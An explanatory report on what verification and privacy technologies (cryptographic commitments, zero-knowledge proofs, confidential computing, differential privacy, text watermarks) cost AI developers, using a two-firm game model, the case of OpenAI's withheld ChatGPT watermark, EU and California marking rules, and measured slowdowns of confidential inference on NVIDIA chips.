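# What verification and privacy technologies cost AI developers, and how those costs can be reduced or shared

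## What the technologies do and why a lone adopter can lose

Companies that build AI models make many claims that outsiders cannot easily check. A company may say that it keeps a customer's documents private, that a particular model wrote an answer, or that a training run used no more computing power than it reported. A verification technology lets one party check another's claim about a model, its data, its output or its use of computers without relying on the other party's word. A privacy-preserving technology lets people use or test data or a model while hiding the contents from some of the parties involved.

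A developer that adopts a verification or privacy technology can lose money, speed, model quality, secrets or customers, while a rival that doesn't adopt it avoids those losses. The problem is worst among frontier developers, which build the most capable models or ones close to them, because they sell similar products and watch each other closely. A frontier developer may think a technology is worth having but not adopt it for fear that a rival without it will gain an advantage.

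### Proving a claim and hiding data

Every check involves a prover, who makes a claim and must support it, and a verifier, who checks it. In a short talk, *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, Trager points out that computer scientists mostly use "verification" to mean something easier, where an engineer checks whether a system under their own control has the right properties. When the verifier is another company or a regulator, the prover controls the system and is trying to convince the verifier. That raises additional technical problems, and most of the tools below exist to deal with them.

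The simplest of these technologies is the cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes a piece of data without revealing it, so anyone can detect a later change. Suppose an auditor tests a model in March, and the developer publishes a code computed from the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. If the developer secretly swaps in another model in June, the code computed from the new weights will not match the published one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent inspection of frontier developers, compares such a code to a fingerprint and suggests using it to monitor a system between inspections.

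A zero-knowledge proof uses cryptography to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the usual classroom example, a colour-blind friend holds a red ball and a green ball that look the same to him, and you want to convince him that the colours differ without telling him which ball is which. He puts the balls behind his back, swaps them or not, shows them again and asks whether he swapped. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and your chance of being right twenty times in a row would be less than one in a million. He ends up convinced and still does not know which ball is red. Similarly, a developer could prove that the model it committed to produced a given answer while keeping the weights secret. Brundage and colleagues describe continuing work on proofs about a model's privacy and fairness, and think the method needs more research before it is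 efficient enough for use at scale.

Another option is a trusted execution environment, a part of a chip that keeps code and data encrypted in use so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report by Miles Brundage and many co-authors, uses the older name "secure enclave" and gives the example of an iPhone with face unlock, which stores its owner's face data in a physically separate part of the phone. The protection is strong, but researchers have broken the assumptions behind some designs.

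Confidential computing means running programs inside trusted execution environments. OpenAI began testing it with a few business customers in November 2026. According to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026), a customer's prompts and the model's responses stay encrypted on isolated hardware while the model processes them, and OpenAI cannot read either.

The customer still needs evidence that the right program is running on that hardware, which attestation provides. The chip uses a secret key in its protected memory to sign a statement of which software it is running, and a remote party checks the signature. A company that pays for a large model over the internet could use attestation to check that the provider has not substituted a smaller, cheaper one.

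Differential privacy protects the people whose records went into the training data by setting a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the resulting model. Developers achieve this by adding random noise. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* explains the idea with a survey that asks an embarrassing yes-or-no question. Each respondent flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, he flips again and answers yes or no according to the second flip. If a share *x* of the respondents would truthfully say yes, the expected share of yes answers is *x*/2 + 1/4, so a surveyor who counts 40 per cent can infer a true share of about 30 per cent. But a single yes doesn't prove much about the person who gave it, because people whose true answer is no still say yes a quarter of the time, compared with three quarters for those whose true answer is yes.

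The formal definition caps that ratio at e^ε, so changing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most that factor. The developer chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller ε means more protection. In the coin survey the ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. The guarantee is narrower than many people expect from the word "privacy", because it limits only what anyone can learn from a person's record being in the data, and others can still learn things about that person from general patterns.

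Proving and hiding are easy to confuse because one product often does both. Zero-knowledge proofs do, and so does confidential computing when it comes with attestation. Attestation by itself only proves which program is running. Differential privacy adds noise to hide individual records, but it gives outsiders no proof, because they cannot tell from the finished model alone that the developer added the noise.

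Developers have a practical reason to want verification and privacy technologies together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists model weights, algorithms, training data and user data as highly sensitive, and these are what an inspector needs to examine. Brundage and colleagues call this problem the transparency-security trade-off, a term from arms control. The information that would reassure the other side is often the riskiest to disclose. A technology that hides data can therefore reduce how much a developer must reveal to prove a claim.

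### What adoption costs

Running cost is the extra computing, energy or waiting time a technology needs each time somebody uses it. Capability cost is the loss in a model's quality. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* cites an early experiment that shows both. Training an image classifier inside a trusted execution environment took 12.9 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 12.3 outside it, and the classifier reached 90.8 per cent accuracy instead of 92.4. The experiment used a small model on an ordinary processor, so its figures are weak evidence about large models on current chips.

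Adopters also face engineering costs, because making a technology work at all takes staff time and scarce skills. By 2020, the main adopters of privacy-preserving machine learning were large technology companies that employed experts in both machine learning and cryptography. Hardware security features are expensive because every new chip design needs fresh investment, which is spread over few chips if the design sells in small numbers. Ordinary programmers also face extra work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review of how software agents get permission to act, reports that developers bypass controls when working with them is harder than working without them.

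Delay cost is the sales and market position a company loses by releasing a model later. Trager gives the example of safety testing, since nobody is using the system while the company tests it. The size of the loss depends on how much being first is worth. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists the usual advantages: patents and secrets, customers who find switching a nuisance, and early access to scarce hardware, data and researchers. It also acknowledges that latecomers often do better, because they can copy the leader's research and know more about the market. If that holds for AI, companies lose little by delaying, and much of the reason to worry about racing disappears.

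Disclosure cost is the harm from trade secrets or unwelcome findings reaching rivals, regulators or the public. It can arise without a leak. A company that publishes an account of its own system's failure takes the bad press alone, while every other developer learns from the account. An honest audit can also drive away customers or lower the share price.

The last cost is that providers who cannot read their customers' conversations lose the ordinary means of noticing that a customer is planning a fraud or a cyberattack. Companies are trying to recover some of this ability through automated monitoring. The American Bazaar's *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI introduced in August 2026 to detect misuse while protecting customers' data. *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports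 that the automated review lets OpenAI's staff complete safety checks without accessing the underlying content. It also reports that Anthropic's counterpart sends warnings from its automatic monitoring directly to the customer, without any Anthropic employee needing to look.

Competitive cost is what a developer loses relative to rivals that do not adopt the same technology. It is not the sum of the other costs. If every developer must pay the same running cost, hardly any of them falls behind the others. A technology that costs almost nothing to run can still have a high competitive cost if customers dislike it and can switch to a rival.

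### A model with two developers

A simple model shows how these costs can stop two firms from adopting the technologies even when each would be better off if both did. The numbers are illustrative rather than measured.

Two identical developers each decide whether to adopt a technology. Adoption costs a firm *c* and earns it *b* from customers who value the technology. It also brings a benefit *s* to both firms, for example because the public comes to trust the whole industry slightly more. (Distrust does spread between firms. Brundage and colleagues cite the 2008 Chinese milk scandal, in which it spread from company to company and lasted for years.) Some customers dislike what the technology does to the product, so a firm that adopts alone loses business worth *d* to its rival. If both adopt, those customers gain nothing by switching, so neither firm loses *d*.

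| Outcome, from one firm's side | Payoff | With *c* = 3, *d* = 4, *b* = 1, *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| It adopts alone | *b* + *s* − *c* − *d* | −4 |
| Only its rival adopts | *s* + *d* | 6 |
| Both adopt | *b* + 2*s* − *c* | 2 |
| Neither adopts | 0 | 0 |

If the rival refuses, a firm gets −4 by adopting and 0 by refusing. If the rival adopts, it gets 2 by adopting and 6 by refusing. Refusing is better by 4 in either case, so both firms refuse and get 0, although each would get 2 if both adopted. This pattern is called the prisoner's dilemma.

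The gap is the same in both cases because adopting changes a firm's own payoff by *b* + *s* − *c* − *d*, whatever the rival does. A firm adopts only if *b* + *s* is greater than *c* + *d*, but both firms gain from adopting together if *b* + 2*s* is greater than *c*. If a technology meets the second condition but not the first, both firms would benefit from adopting it together, but neither will adopt it on its own. Each firm ignores the benefit to its rival and counts the business it would lose to its rival, even though the two firms together don't lose that business.

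Making the technology cheaper is not enough to make adoption worthwhile here. If *c* falls from 3 to 1, a firm still loses 2 by adopting, and even if the technology is free, the firm loses 1 because customers leave. At the original cost of 3, a subsidy would have to be greater than 4, which is more than the technology costs. Trager makes a related point about safety research. If somebody finds a way to make systems safer at every level of performance, competing firms may use the gain to increase performance, moving to a less safe point on the new trade-off, unless each can be sure that the others are holding back too.

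A penalty for refusing does work if its expected size is greater than 4. The fine must be larger than that because regulators miss some violations. It must exceed 8 if they catch half of violations and 40 if they catch one in ten. The same arithmetic applies to the penalties in the audit and disclosure laws of California, Illinois and the European Union. Verification technology can also reduce the fines needed by helping regulators detect more violations.

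A firm also adopts, without any law and whatever its rival does, if customers who value the technology bring in more than 5 instead of 1. Smaller changes may also be enough when combined. If the cost and the business at risk both fall to 1, adopting alone leaves a firm better off by 1, though neither change would be enough by itself.

The model so far covers a single decision, but real companies face the same choice every year. Suppose each firm adopts for as long as its rival does and stops for good once the rival stops. A firm that stops gains 6 that year and nothing afterwards, while one that continues gains 2 every year. Continuing is at least as good if the firm values money next year at two thirds or more of the same amount today. This arrangement works only if each firm can quickly tell whether the other has stopped, which is difficult because a company's internal practices are hard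 to see from outside.

The game changes if the business a lone adopter loses goes to neither firm. A law office that finds a protected service too slow, for example, might keep the work in-house instead of taking it to the competitor. With *c* at 2 and the other numbers unchanged, a lone adopter gets −3 and its rival gets 2. Each firm gets 3 if both adopt and nothing if both refuse. A firm still does badly by going first, but if its rival adopts, it now gets 3 by following and only 2 by staying out, so it follows. This is a stag hunt, named after the story of hunters who can catch a stag together but are each tempted to go off after a hare.

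In a stag hunt, a firm will adopt if it is confident enough that its rival will too. If it puts the probability of that at *p*, adopting is worth 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*) and refusing is worth 2*p*, so it adopts when *p* is above three quarters. A cheaper technology helps a good deal here, because the threshold falls to one half at a cost of 1 and to one quarter at no cost. If the firm has proof that its rival has adopted, it does better by adopting too. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the same proof doesn't give the firm a reason to adopt, because it can collect 6 by refusing.

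Where departing customers go therefore matters a great deal, though debates about the price of a technology seldom address it. The model leaves out third firms. If both developers adopt the technology and a newcomer does not, the newcomer can take customers from both, and an agreement between the two does not protect them.

### Where the argument comes from

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, made the general argument in 2019. It went beyond verification and privacy to cover all the work that keeps a system's risk of harm at a level most people would tolerate, including testing, studying social effects and delaying a release when necessary.

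The paper starts from the ordinary reasons companies make safe products, which are customers, liability and regulation, and explains why each may be weak for AI. Buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, and often the company and the regulator cannot either. Many harms fall on people who never bought the product. Regulators must understand a technology that changes quickly, and companies can move abroad. When firms compete, one that spends less on safety gains on its rivals, which gives them a reason to spend less too. The paper asks why drug companies, which also gain from being early, do not race to the bottom in this way. The answer it finds most plausible is that regulation, liability and the market already make those companies pay for their failures.

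Their own game has two companies that each cooperate or defect, with no specific numbers, and the model above is a special case of it. They use it to identify five factors that make cooperation more likely. In the model above, these are a higher probability that the rival adopts, a higher payoff when both adopt (2 in the first version), a smaller loss for a lone adopter (−4), a smaller gain for a lone holdout (6), and a worse outcome when neither adopts (0). A fine for refusing to adopt lowers both of the last two payoffs. OpenAI's summary, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), lists four recommended strategies: communicating risks and benefits, collaborating on technical work, being more transparent, and creating incentives to keep to standards.

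Askell and colleagues describe their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first is worth at least a moderate amount. They assume that companies are motivated only by profit, though they don't believe this, and they warn that describing companies this way can help make it true. They also admit that real cooperation comes in degrees and that a company may not be able to tell whether another has kept its word.

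*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* took up that last difficulty a year later. One of its questions is whether a developer can verify that its competitors follow good practice instead of cutting corners. The paper defines verifiable claims as statements that evidence could show to be false, and recommends ten steps towards making more such claims, from outside audits to security features in AI chips. It acknowledges that narrow claims are easier to verify than the broad ones people care about, and that customers may not demand proof even when they could have it.

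Together, the two works suggest a circular problem. Companies would cooperate more readily if they could check on one another, but checking has its own costs, and a company that bears them alone may end up worse off. The same dilemma can therefore discourage companies from adopting the technologies meant to resolve it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds the same uneven split in its field, where the operators of software tools would bear the cost of stricter checks and other parties would get most of the benefit. It compares this to the slow adoption of the certificates that let a browser confirm a website's identity and the standards that let a mail server confirm a sender's.

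### The objection that trust sells

The main objection is that the illustration's numbers are wrong. If enough customers want proof, *b* is large. If they leave the firm that cannot offer it, the adopter gains the custom *d* instead of losing it, and adoption pays for itself.

Economists have long held a version of this view. As Askell and colleagues summarise it, buyers who know how safe products are will pay less for dangerous ones, and a company that expects to be in business for years has reason to protect its reputation. Brundage and colleagues apply the idea to audits. A developer that passes a strict audit can show the result to government buyers, firms in regulated industries and insurers. Without audits, a careless company can make the same assurances as a careful one at less expense, and buyers cannot tell them apart. Brundage and colleagues cite Underwriters Laboratories, an independent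 testing organisation, as evidence that manufacturers will pay for a certificate if customers avoid goods without one.

There are signs of such demand in AI. 凤凰网 suggests that companies still hesitating to buy may soon treat verifiable privacy as a requirement rather than an extra. Anthropic doesn't charge for its version, and customers pay only their own cloud provider for storage and traffic. A company that gives away such a feature presumably expects to recover the cost through additional business, although it might also be matching a rival.

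The objection is serious, but it is easier to believe about some buyers than others. A bank has lawyers who read the terms and a regulator who asks about them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* notes that private users often say they care about privacy and then choose what is convenient. Brundage and colleagues make the commercial case for audits but do not think markets will be enough, because some frontier developers hardly sell to businesses, others may see a short-term gain in cutting corners, and responsible companies may be at a disadvantage if only some submit to audits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise says that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages" against those that put speed first.

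Neither side of this argument can be right in general, because the outcome depends on what adoption costs, how many customers will pay for it, how many will leave and where they will go, all of which vary by technology. The cases below test the argument, starting with a tool for marking AI-written text that OpenAI built but did not release.

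## The text watermark OpenAI built and did not release

By 2023 OpenAI had a tool that could recognise text written by ChatGPT, but it did not release it. The tool relied on a text watermark, a pattern in a model's choice of words that readers do not notice but a detector with a secret key can find. A watermark costs almost nothing to run, but in the two-developer model, firms refuse even a free technology if adopting it alone would drive customers to a rival. OpenAI had surveyed its users about that risk.

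### How the pattern gets into the text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", where either "overcast" or "grey" would fit and a random number determines which is chosen. The watermark replaces that random number with one calculated from a secret key and the preceding few words. Anyone with the key can later repeat the calculation and check whether the text matches it more often than it would by chance.

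*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's version, SynthID-Text, which chooses each word through a tournament between candidates. In the smallest possible tournament, the model draws two candidates from its usual probabilities and may draw the same word twice. The key and the preceding words determine a score of 0 or 1 for every word in the vocabulary, and each score looks like a coin toss to anyone without the key. The candidate with the higher score wins, and ties are broken at random. The real system uses more candidates and more rounds.

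If the two candidates differ, the chosen word scores 1 three times in four, because it scores 0 only when both do. If the model draws the same word twice, that word scores 1 half the time. With "overcast" and "grey" at 50 per cent each, the candidates differ half the time, so the chosen word scores 1 in 62.5 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent in human-written text. The scores change with the preceding words, so neither word gains an advantage over many sentences. But after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the model will draw "Mathematica" both times, so that word carries no watermark.

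The watermark is easier to detect in longer passages. If 60 per cent of the words in watermarked text score 1, a detector that flags 100-word passages with at least 62 such words will wrongly flag about 1 per cent of human passages and catch only 38 per cent of watermarked ones. For 400-word passages, a threshold of 224 keeps false alarms at about 1 per cent and catches 95 per cent of watermarked passages. Detection improves because the expected excess over one half grows fourfold, from 10 words to 40, while the typical chance variation only doubles, from 5 words to 10.

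Changing a word also disrupts the scores of the words that follow, because each score depends on the preceding words too. If each score uses the four previous words and an editor changes a quarter of the words at random, only 24 per cent of positions (0.75⁵) keep both their word and its context. The same detector would then catch about 8 per cent of the 400-word passages.

Some older schemes use the key to put words on a "green list" and raise the model's scores for all of them. This changes how likely the model is to choose each word, and Nemecek and colleagues note that it reduces the model's capability by a modest but measurable amount. Schemes that replace only the source of randomness don't change how likely any single answer is, although repeated answers to the same prompt can become more alike.

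### Why OpenAI held it back

The Wall Street Journal published an article about the watermark on 4 August 2024. According to its opening, which Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* reproduces, OpenAI staff had argued about the project for roughly two years, and the tool had been ready for about a year. One person told the paper that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button". *OpenAI's unreleased ChatGPT detector*, a newsletter summary of the article, gives the detection rate as 99.9 per cent when ChatGPT has written enough new text. That figure means little without the rate of false alarms, which the summary omits.

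Willison (2024) quotes the paper's account of two surveys from April 2023. In a worldwide survey that OpenAI commissioned, people supported the idea of a detection tool by four to one. In a survey of ChatGPT users, 69 per cent thought the technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30 per cent said they would use ChatGPT less if it deployed watermarks and a rival didn't.

OpenAI gave different reasons. On the day the article appeared, it updated its May post, *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), to say that its method was highly accurate and still worked after local changes such as paraphrasing. But a user could defeat it by translating the text, rewording it with another model, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between all the words and then deleting it. OpenAI also worried about stigmatising people who use AI to write in a second language,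 and pointed out that even a low rate of false alarms produces many of them at scale. If schools checked ten million honest essays with a detector that wrongly flags one in a thousand, it would flag 10,000 of them.

These problems are real, and the one about language is easy to see in Anthropic's current watermark, which marks every translation Claude produces because Claude chooses all the words. A student who drafts an essay in Portuguese and has Claude translate it will hand in fully marked text, while a student who writes in English and has Claude correct the grammar will probably hand in almost no marked text.

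Still, the survey probably mattered a great deal. OpenAI had asked its users about the exact situation in which a lone adopter loses. The Journal's article, as OODA Loop reproduces it, describes employees torn between the company's commitment to transparency and their desire to attract and keep users. The people who wanted detection were largely teachers and the general public, who were not the ones paying for ChatGPT. In the model's terms, *b* was small and *d* looked large.

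It is hard to tell how large the loss would have been. People often say they will give up a product and then don't, and "use less" might mean only a little less. If the 30 per cent who said they would use ChatGPT less were average users and cut back by a fifth, its total use would fall by 6 per cent. Some of them might also have used chatbots less without moving to a rival, so OpenAI would have lost business that no competitor gained.

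The technical and commercial objections also reinforce each other, since a watermark that cheaters can remove in a minute has less benefit to justify losing customers. I think treating either objection as a pretext would oversimplify the evidence.

 

OpenAI's later conduct helps to separate its technical reasons for withholding the watermark from its competitive ones. In October 2026, when the law required it to mark its text, OpenAI announced a text watermark with much the same weaknesses. Those weaknesses therefore did not rule out a release once rivals had to mark their text too, although a company that must obey a law may still think the tool is a poor one. The technical problems had already made the original decision close, and the competitive disadvantage was probably enough to settle it against release.

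The case also shows the limits of shared voluntary commitments. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the White House secured such commitments from Google, OpenAI and others in the summer of 2023 to develop ways of telling users when content is AI-generated, such as watermarks. OpenAI developed a watermark for text, but the commitment did not lead it to release the watermark.

### Google's live test and the reaction to Claude

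Google, unlike OpenAI, deployed its text watermark. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) announced in May 2024 that SynthID would mark text in the Gemini app and website. That October, the company published the results of a test on about 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024), users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no difference in quality between the two groups.

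Ratings of this kind are a rough measure, and Google ran the test itself. Nemecek and colleagues tried the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The watermark made no more difference to prose than changing the random seed did. It lowered the correctness of code by three points on one model and by too little to measure on the other, while detection in code stayed near chance. Programmers could therefore get slightly less reliable code with a watermark that can hardly be detected in it. Anthropic says its watermark does not act where code must be exact, but outsiders cannot compare Claude's output with and without it.

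Google's test measured the watermark's effect on the model's capability, but it could not measure how many customers would leave if they learned about it. Anthropic's experience in August 2026 is better evidence of how customers react. After the company disclosed that new Claude models would watermark all their text, with no way to opt out, the business press reported that users were cancelling subscriptions in protest. Nemecek and colleagues also report that a GitHub tool advertised as removing the watermark received more than ten thousand stars within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. These reports don't quantify lost sales, but they show that some customers object to an invisible watermark.

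Google probably had less to lose than OpenAI. It earns most of its money from advertising, while OpenAI depended heavily on ChatGPT, the chatbot students knew best. Google also runs a search engine and a video site that get worse when unlabelled AI material fills them, so it benefits more when such material is easy to identify. OpenAI's tool had also become known as a way to catch cheats, whereas Google presented SynthID as a general way to identify AI content.

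### What the companies mark now

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI planned to add its new text watermark, textGrain, to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the European Union within weeks of 5 October 2026. The watermark is off by default for businesses that build on OpenAI's models, but they can turn it on anywhere. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector, because OpenAI worries about missed watermarks and false alarms.

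With a target false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the detector found the watermark in about 80 per cent of 200-token passages on psychology and 95 per cent of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics. The 17 per cent in Rijo's title is the detection rate after a quarter of the words had changed.

Part of this weakness may come from textGrain's design, which limits how far the key determines each word so that the model can still give varied answers to the same prompt. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, analyze how this limit affects detection. They consider a text of *n* words in which the share of words that keep their watermark after editing shrinks like *n*^(−*p*), and the model's freedom of choice shrinks like *n*^(−*q*). In the basic version of textGrain, detection is possible only if *p* + *q* is below 1/2, while for two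 earlier schemes 2*p* + *q* need only be below 1.

For a text of 10,000 words with *q* at 1/4, and ignoring constant factors, textGrain needs about 1,000 surviving words to be detected, while the earlier schemes need about 320. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also construct a toy scheme that preserves as much variety as textGrain and remains detectable where textGrain is not, so preserving variety does not require this loss of detectability. OpenAI found that textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tried, but published no figures for these comparisons.

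Anthropic watermarks text from every Claude model launched since 2 August 2026, in all its products, and is adding the watermark to older models. It says it does this worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region. Google has watermarked text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024. InfoQ (2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta attach both signed records of origin and invisible watermarks to images.

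### The marking duties in Europe and California

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. The law firm Paul, Weiss gives 2 February 2027 as the deadline for making watermark detection work across providers. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

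The law requires marks to be effective, robust, reliable and interoperable, but only as far as is technically feasible. About 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, have signed a voluntary code of practice that allows watermarking as one way to comply and commits them to providing detection.

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, does not cover text, so it does not address OpenAI's fear of losing customers over a text watermark. The law applies to images, video and audio from systems with more than a million monthly users, and requires a hidden mark, the option of a visible label, and a free public detector. A 2025 amendment delayed its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

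### Whether a duty on everyone keeps the customers

In the two-developer model, a firm loses *d* only if it alone adopts watermarking, so requiring both firms to watermark removes that loss. Article 50 does roughly this for the large chatbots in Europe. Once both Claude and ChatGPT carry a watermark, a user in Berlin who dislikes Claude's gains little by switching to ChatGPT.

The same law has also created a difference outside Europe, where Anthropic marks its text and OpenAI by default does not. An American who objects to watermarks therefore has a reason to prefer ChatGPT. Reece (2026), a software developer who thinks the effort is largely misguided, drew the same contrast on the day of OpenAI's announcement. A regional requirement protects a company from losing customers only where its rivals must comply too, so a company that cannot limit the mark to that region risks losing customers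 elsewhere.

Providers may also compete by using weak watermarks. A company chooses how strong its watermark is and how predictable text must be before the mark is turned off, and Nemecek and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company can inspect either setting. A provider could nominally meet the duty with a mark too weak to detect in most passages. Nemecek and colleagues want independent audits, a shared test and the release of matched outputs with and without the watermark, which would make this harder.

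Watermarking is harder to enforce on open-weight models, because the watermark is applied when the software picks each word, and anyone who runs a model on their own computer can delete that step. Article 50 of the AI Act covers open-source systems, but it binds providers of AI systems, and a file of weights may not count as a system by itself. Even if every publisher of weights complied, people who download them could still remove the watermark. From 2027, California's 2025 amendment bars websites from knowingly hosting models that omit the required marks, but again this does not apply to text.

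Such a model can defeat ChatGPT's watermark by rewording a finished essay, one of the methods OpenAI listed in 2024. This doesn't require a model as good as ChatGPT, and a small one on a laptop can do it. This weakens the watermark but also reduces the competitive cost, because a user who wants unmarked text can keep the ChatGPT subscription and reword the output with another model. Most people will not take the trouble. A duty on all providers to watermark can therefore keep most ordinary customers from leaving for another large chatbot, while the people most determined to hide their use of AI escape detection.

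How much evasion matters depends on what the watermark is for. It is a poor way to catch people who carefully hide their use of AI. Brookings argues that a realistic aim is to make evasion harder, so that most AI-generated content remains identifiable. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Axios in 2024 that regulators had no way to know what share of the content on Facebook or X came from AI, and that watermarks from the five largest providers would make that share much easier to determine. Such an estimate would still be useful if some people removed the watermark, although it would be too low.

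## The measured price of running AI on confidential chips

Some business customers want confidential computing, but it can slow a developer's chips, so a developer that uses it may need to buy more chips than a rival that doesn't. Published measurements of the slowdown range from almost nothing to more than a third, and most of that variation comes from differences in software and workload.

### How a request travels through the machine

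An AI server contains ordinary processors, which receive requests and issue commands, and often eight AI chips, which do nearly all the arithmetic. Recent Intel and AMD processors can run a confidential virtual machine, a self-contained software computer running inside a trusted execution environment. NVIDIA extended this protection to its AI chips with the Hopper generation (H100 and H200) and kept it in Blackwell (B200 and B300).

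The first step is attestation, in which a checking service compares the AI chip's signed report and the virtual machine's measurements with a list of approved values at start-up, as NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains. If they match, the model's owner can release the key that decrypts the weights. Attestation usually happens once, so it does not delay individual requests. In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) timed attestation at 1.16 seconds on an H200 server, with no network delay because the checking service ran on the same machine.

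The customer's prompt then has to reach the AI chip. An unprotected AI chip fetches data straight from the processor's memory, but a confidential virtual machine does not allow that. Instead, the processor encrypts the data and copies it to a shared staging area, and the AI chip collects it from there and decrypts it. Yin and Wang (*The Serialized Bridge*, 2026) found that this process cut the transfer rate on a B300 from 55 gigabytes a second to 11. The lower rate hardly matters for a prompt, which is small, but it matters a good deal when the server loads a whole model.

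In confidential mode, sending commands to the AI chip adds more delay than sending it data. The processor sends the chip many small commands, and each one crosses an encrypted channel. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured 15.7 microseconds per command on a B200 with the protection on and 3.45 with it off, a difference of about 12. One step of text generation, which adds a token to every answer in progress, took about 185 commands in vLLM, a widely used serving program, so the protection should add about 2.2 milliseconds per step. The measured increase with eight answers in progress was 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79.

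The delay per step stays about the same however many answers are in progress, so a busy server spreads it over more customers. Software can also avoid most of the delay by recording a sequence of commands once and replaying it with a single command. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, this reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

The processor also has to copy each new token back from the AI chip. It normally prepares the next step during the copy, but with protection on, the copy blocks the program until it finishes, leaving the AI chip idle. Programmers can fix this by moving the copy to a separate thread so that the main program can continue.

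Large models run on several AI chips, which exchange partial results many times for every token. Blackwell chips encrypt this traffic, and Asad and Grunseid found that the links between them lost 10 to 18 per cent of their capacity, which they attribute to the encryption. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, doubt that explanation because Hopper chips do not encrypt these links yet showed almost the same delay for short messages (9 to 13 microseconds, compared with 10 to 15 on Blackwell). They suspect that NVIDIA's closed firmware adds a fixed set-up delay. Under either explanation, splitting a model over fewer chips reduces the slowdown.

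Confidential computing barely slows the arithmetic itself. Once weights and prompts are in the AI chip's own memory, the chip protects them by blocking outside access instead of encrypting them, so its calculations run on ordinary unencrypted numbers. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed.

### Tuned and untuned software on Blackwell

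Asad and Grunseid ran the same jobs with confidential computing on and off, on one server with eight B200 GPUs and identical disks. Both work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company that benefits if the measured loss is small, but their method was careful. They restarted the server between runs because leftovers from earlier jobs distorted the results. An early run without a restart showed a 16 per cent performance loss on a job whose actual loss was 2 per cent.

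The main test used MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters. With well-configured software, throughput (the number of tokens a server produces per second) fell by about 3 per cent on eight chips and 1.5 per cent on four. These figures are for answers of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. With answers of 256 tokens, an ordinary length for a chatbot reply, the loss on eight chips was 14 per cent, because the chips exchange a lot of data while processing the prompt, and that step is a larger share of the work when the answer is short. For models that reason at length before they answer, the loss will be closer to 3 per cent.

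With standard software on a single chip, a small model, Qwen3-8B, lost 34 to 39 per cent, mostly because of the blocked copy. After Asad and Grunseid applied the fix, the loss on one chip was generally about 1 per cent or less, but they measured this on a model nine times larger, where fixed delays would have mattered less even without the fix. The fix cut the time per token from 8.68 milliseconds to 5.63, about the same as without protection, which is better evidence that it works.

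Others who sell the technology report the same pattern. Verma and Drean, whose company Tinfoil runs every model it serves in confidential mode, found a slowdown of about 1 per cent on a B300 with adapted software and about 30 per cent with standard vLLM. NVIDIA's own B300 results show losses of 1.0 to 7.5 per cent across fourteen settings, with an average of 3.9 per cent. Only two of the settings reached the 98 per cent of normal performance that NVIDIA advertises.

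Yin and Wang, who work at the confidential-computing firm Phala, measured losses of 13 to 28 per cent on a busy B300 with standard software. In one test, they recovered 57 per cent of the loss by turning off a feature that prepares the next step early, which had become counterproductive in confidential mode. The confidential server then produced 4,104 tokens a second, 9 per cent less than the 4,522 from an unprotected server with the feature on. This is the relevant comparison for competitive cost, because a rival without the protection would leave the feature on. Yin and Wang conclude that the loss nearly vanishes because they compare against an unprotected server with the feature also turned off, which is only about 1 per cent faster.

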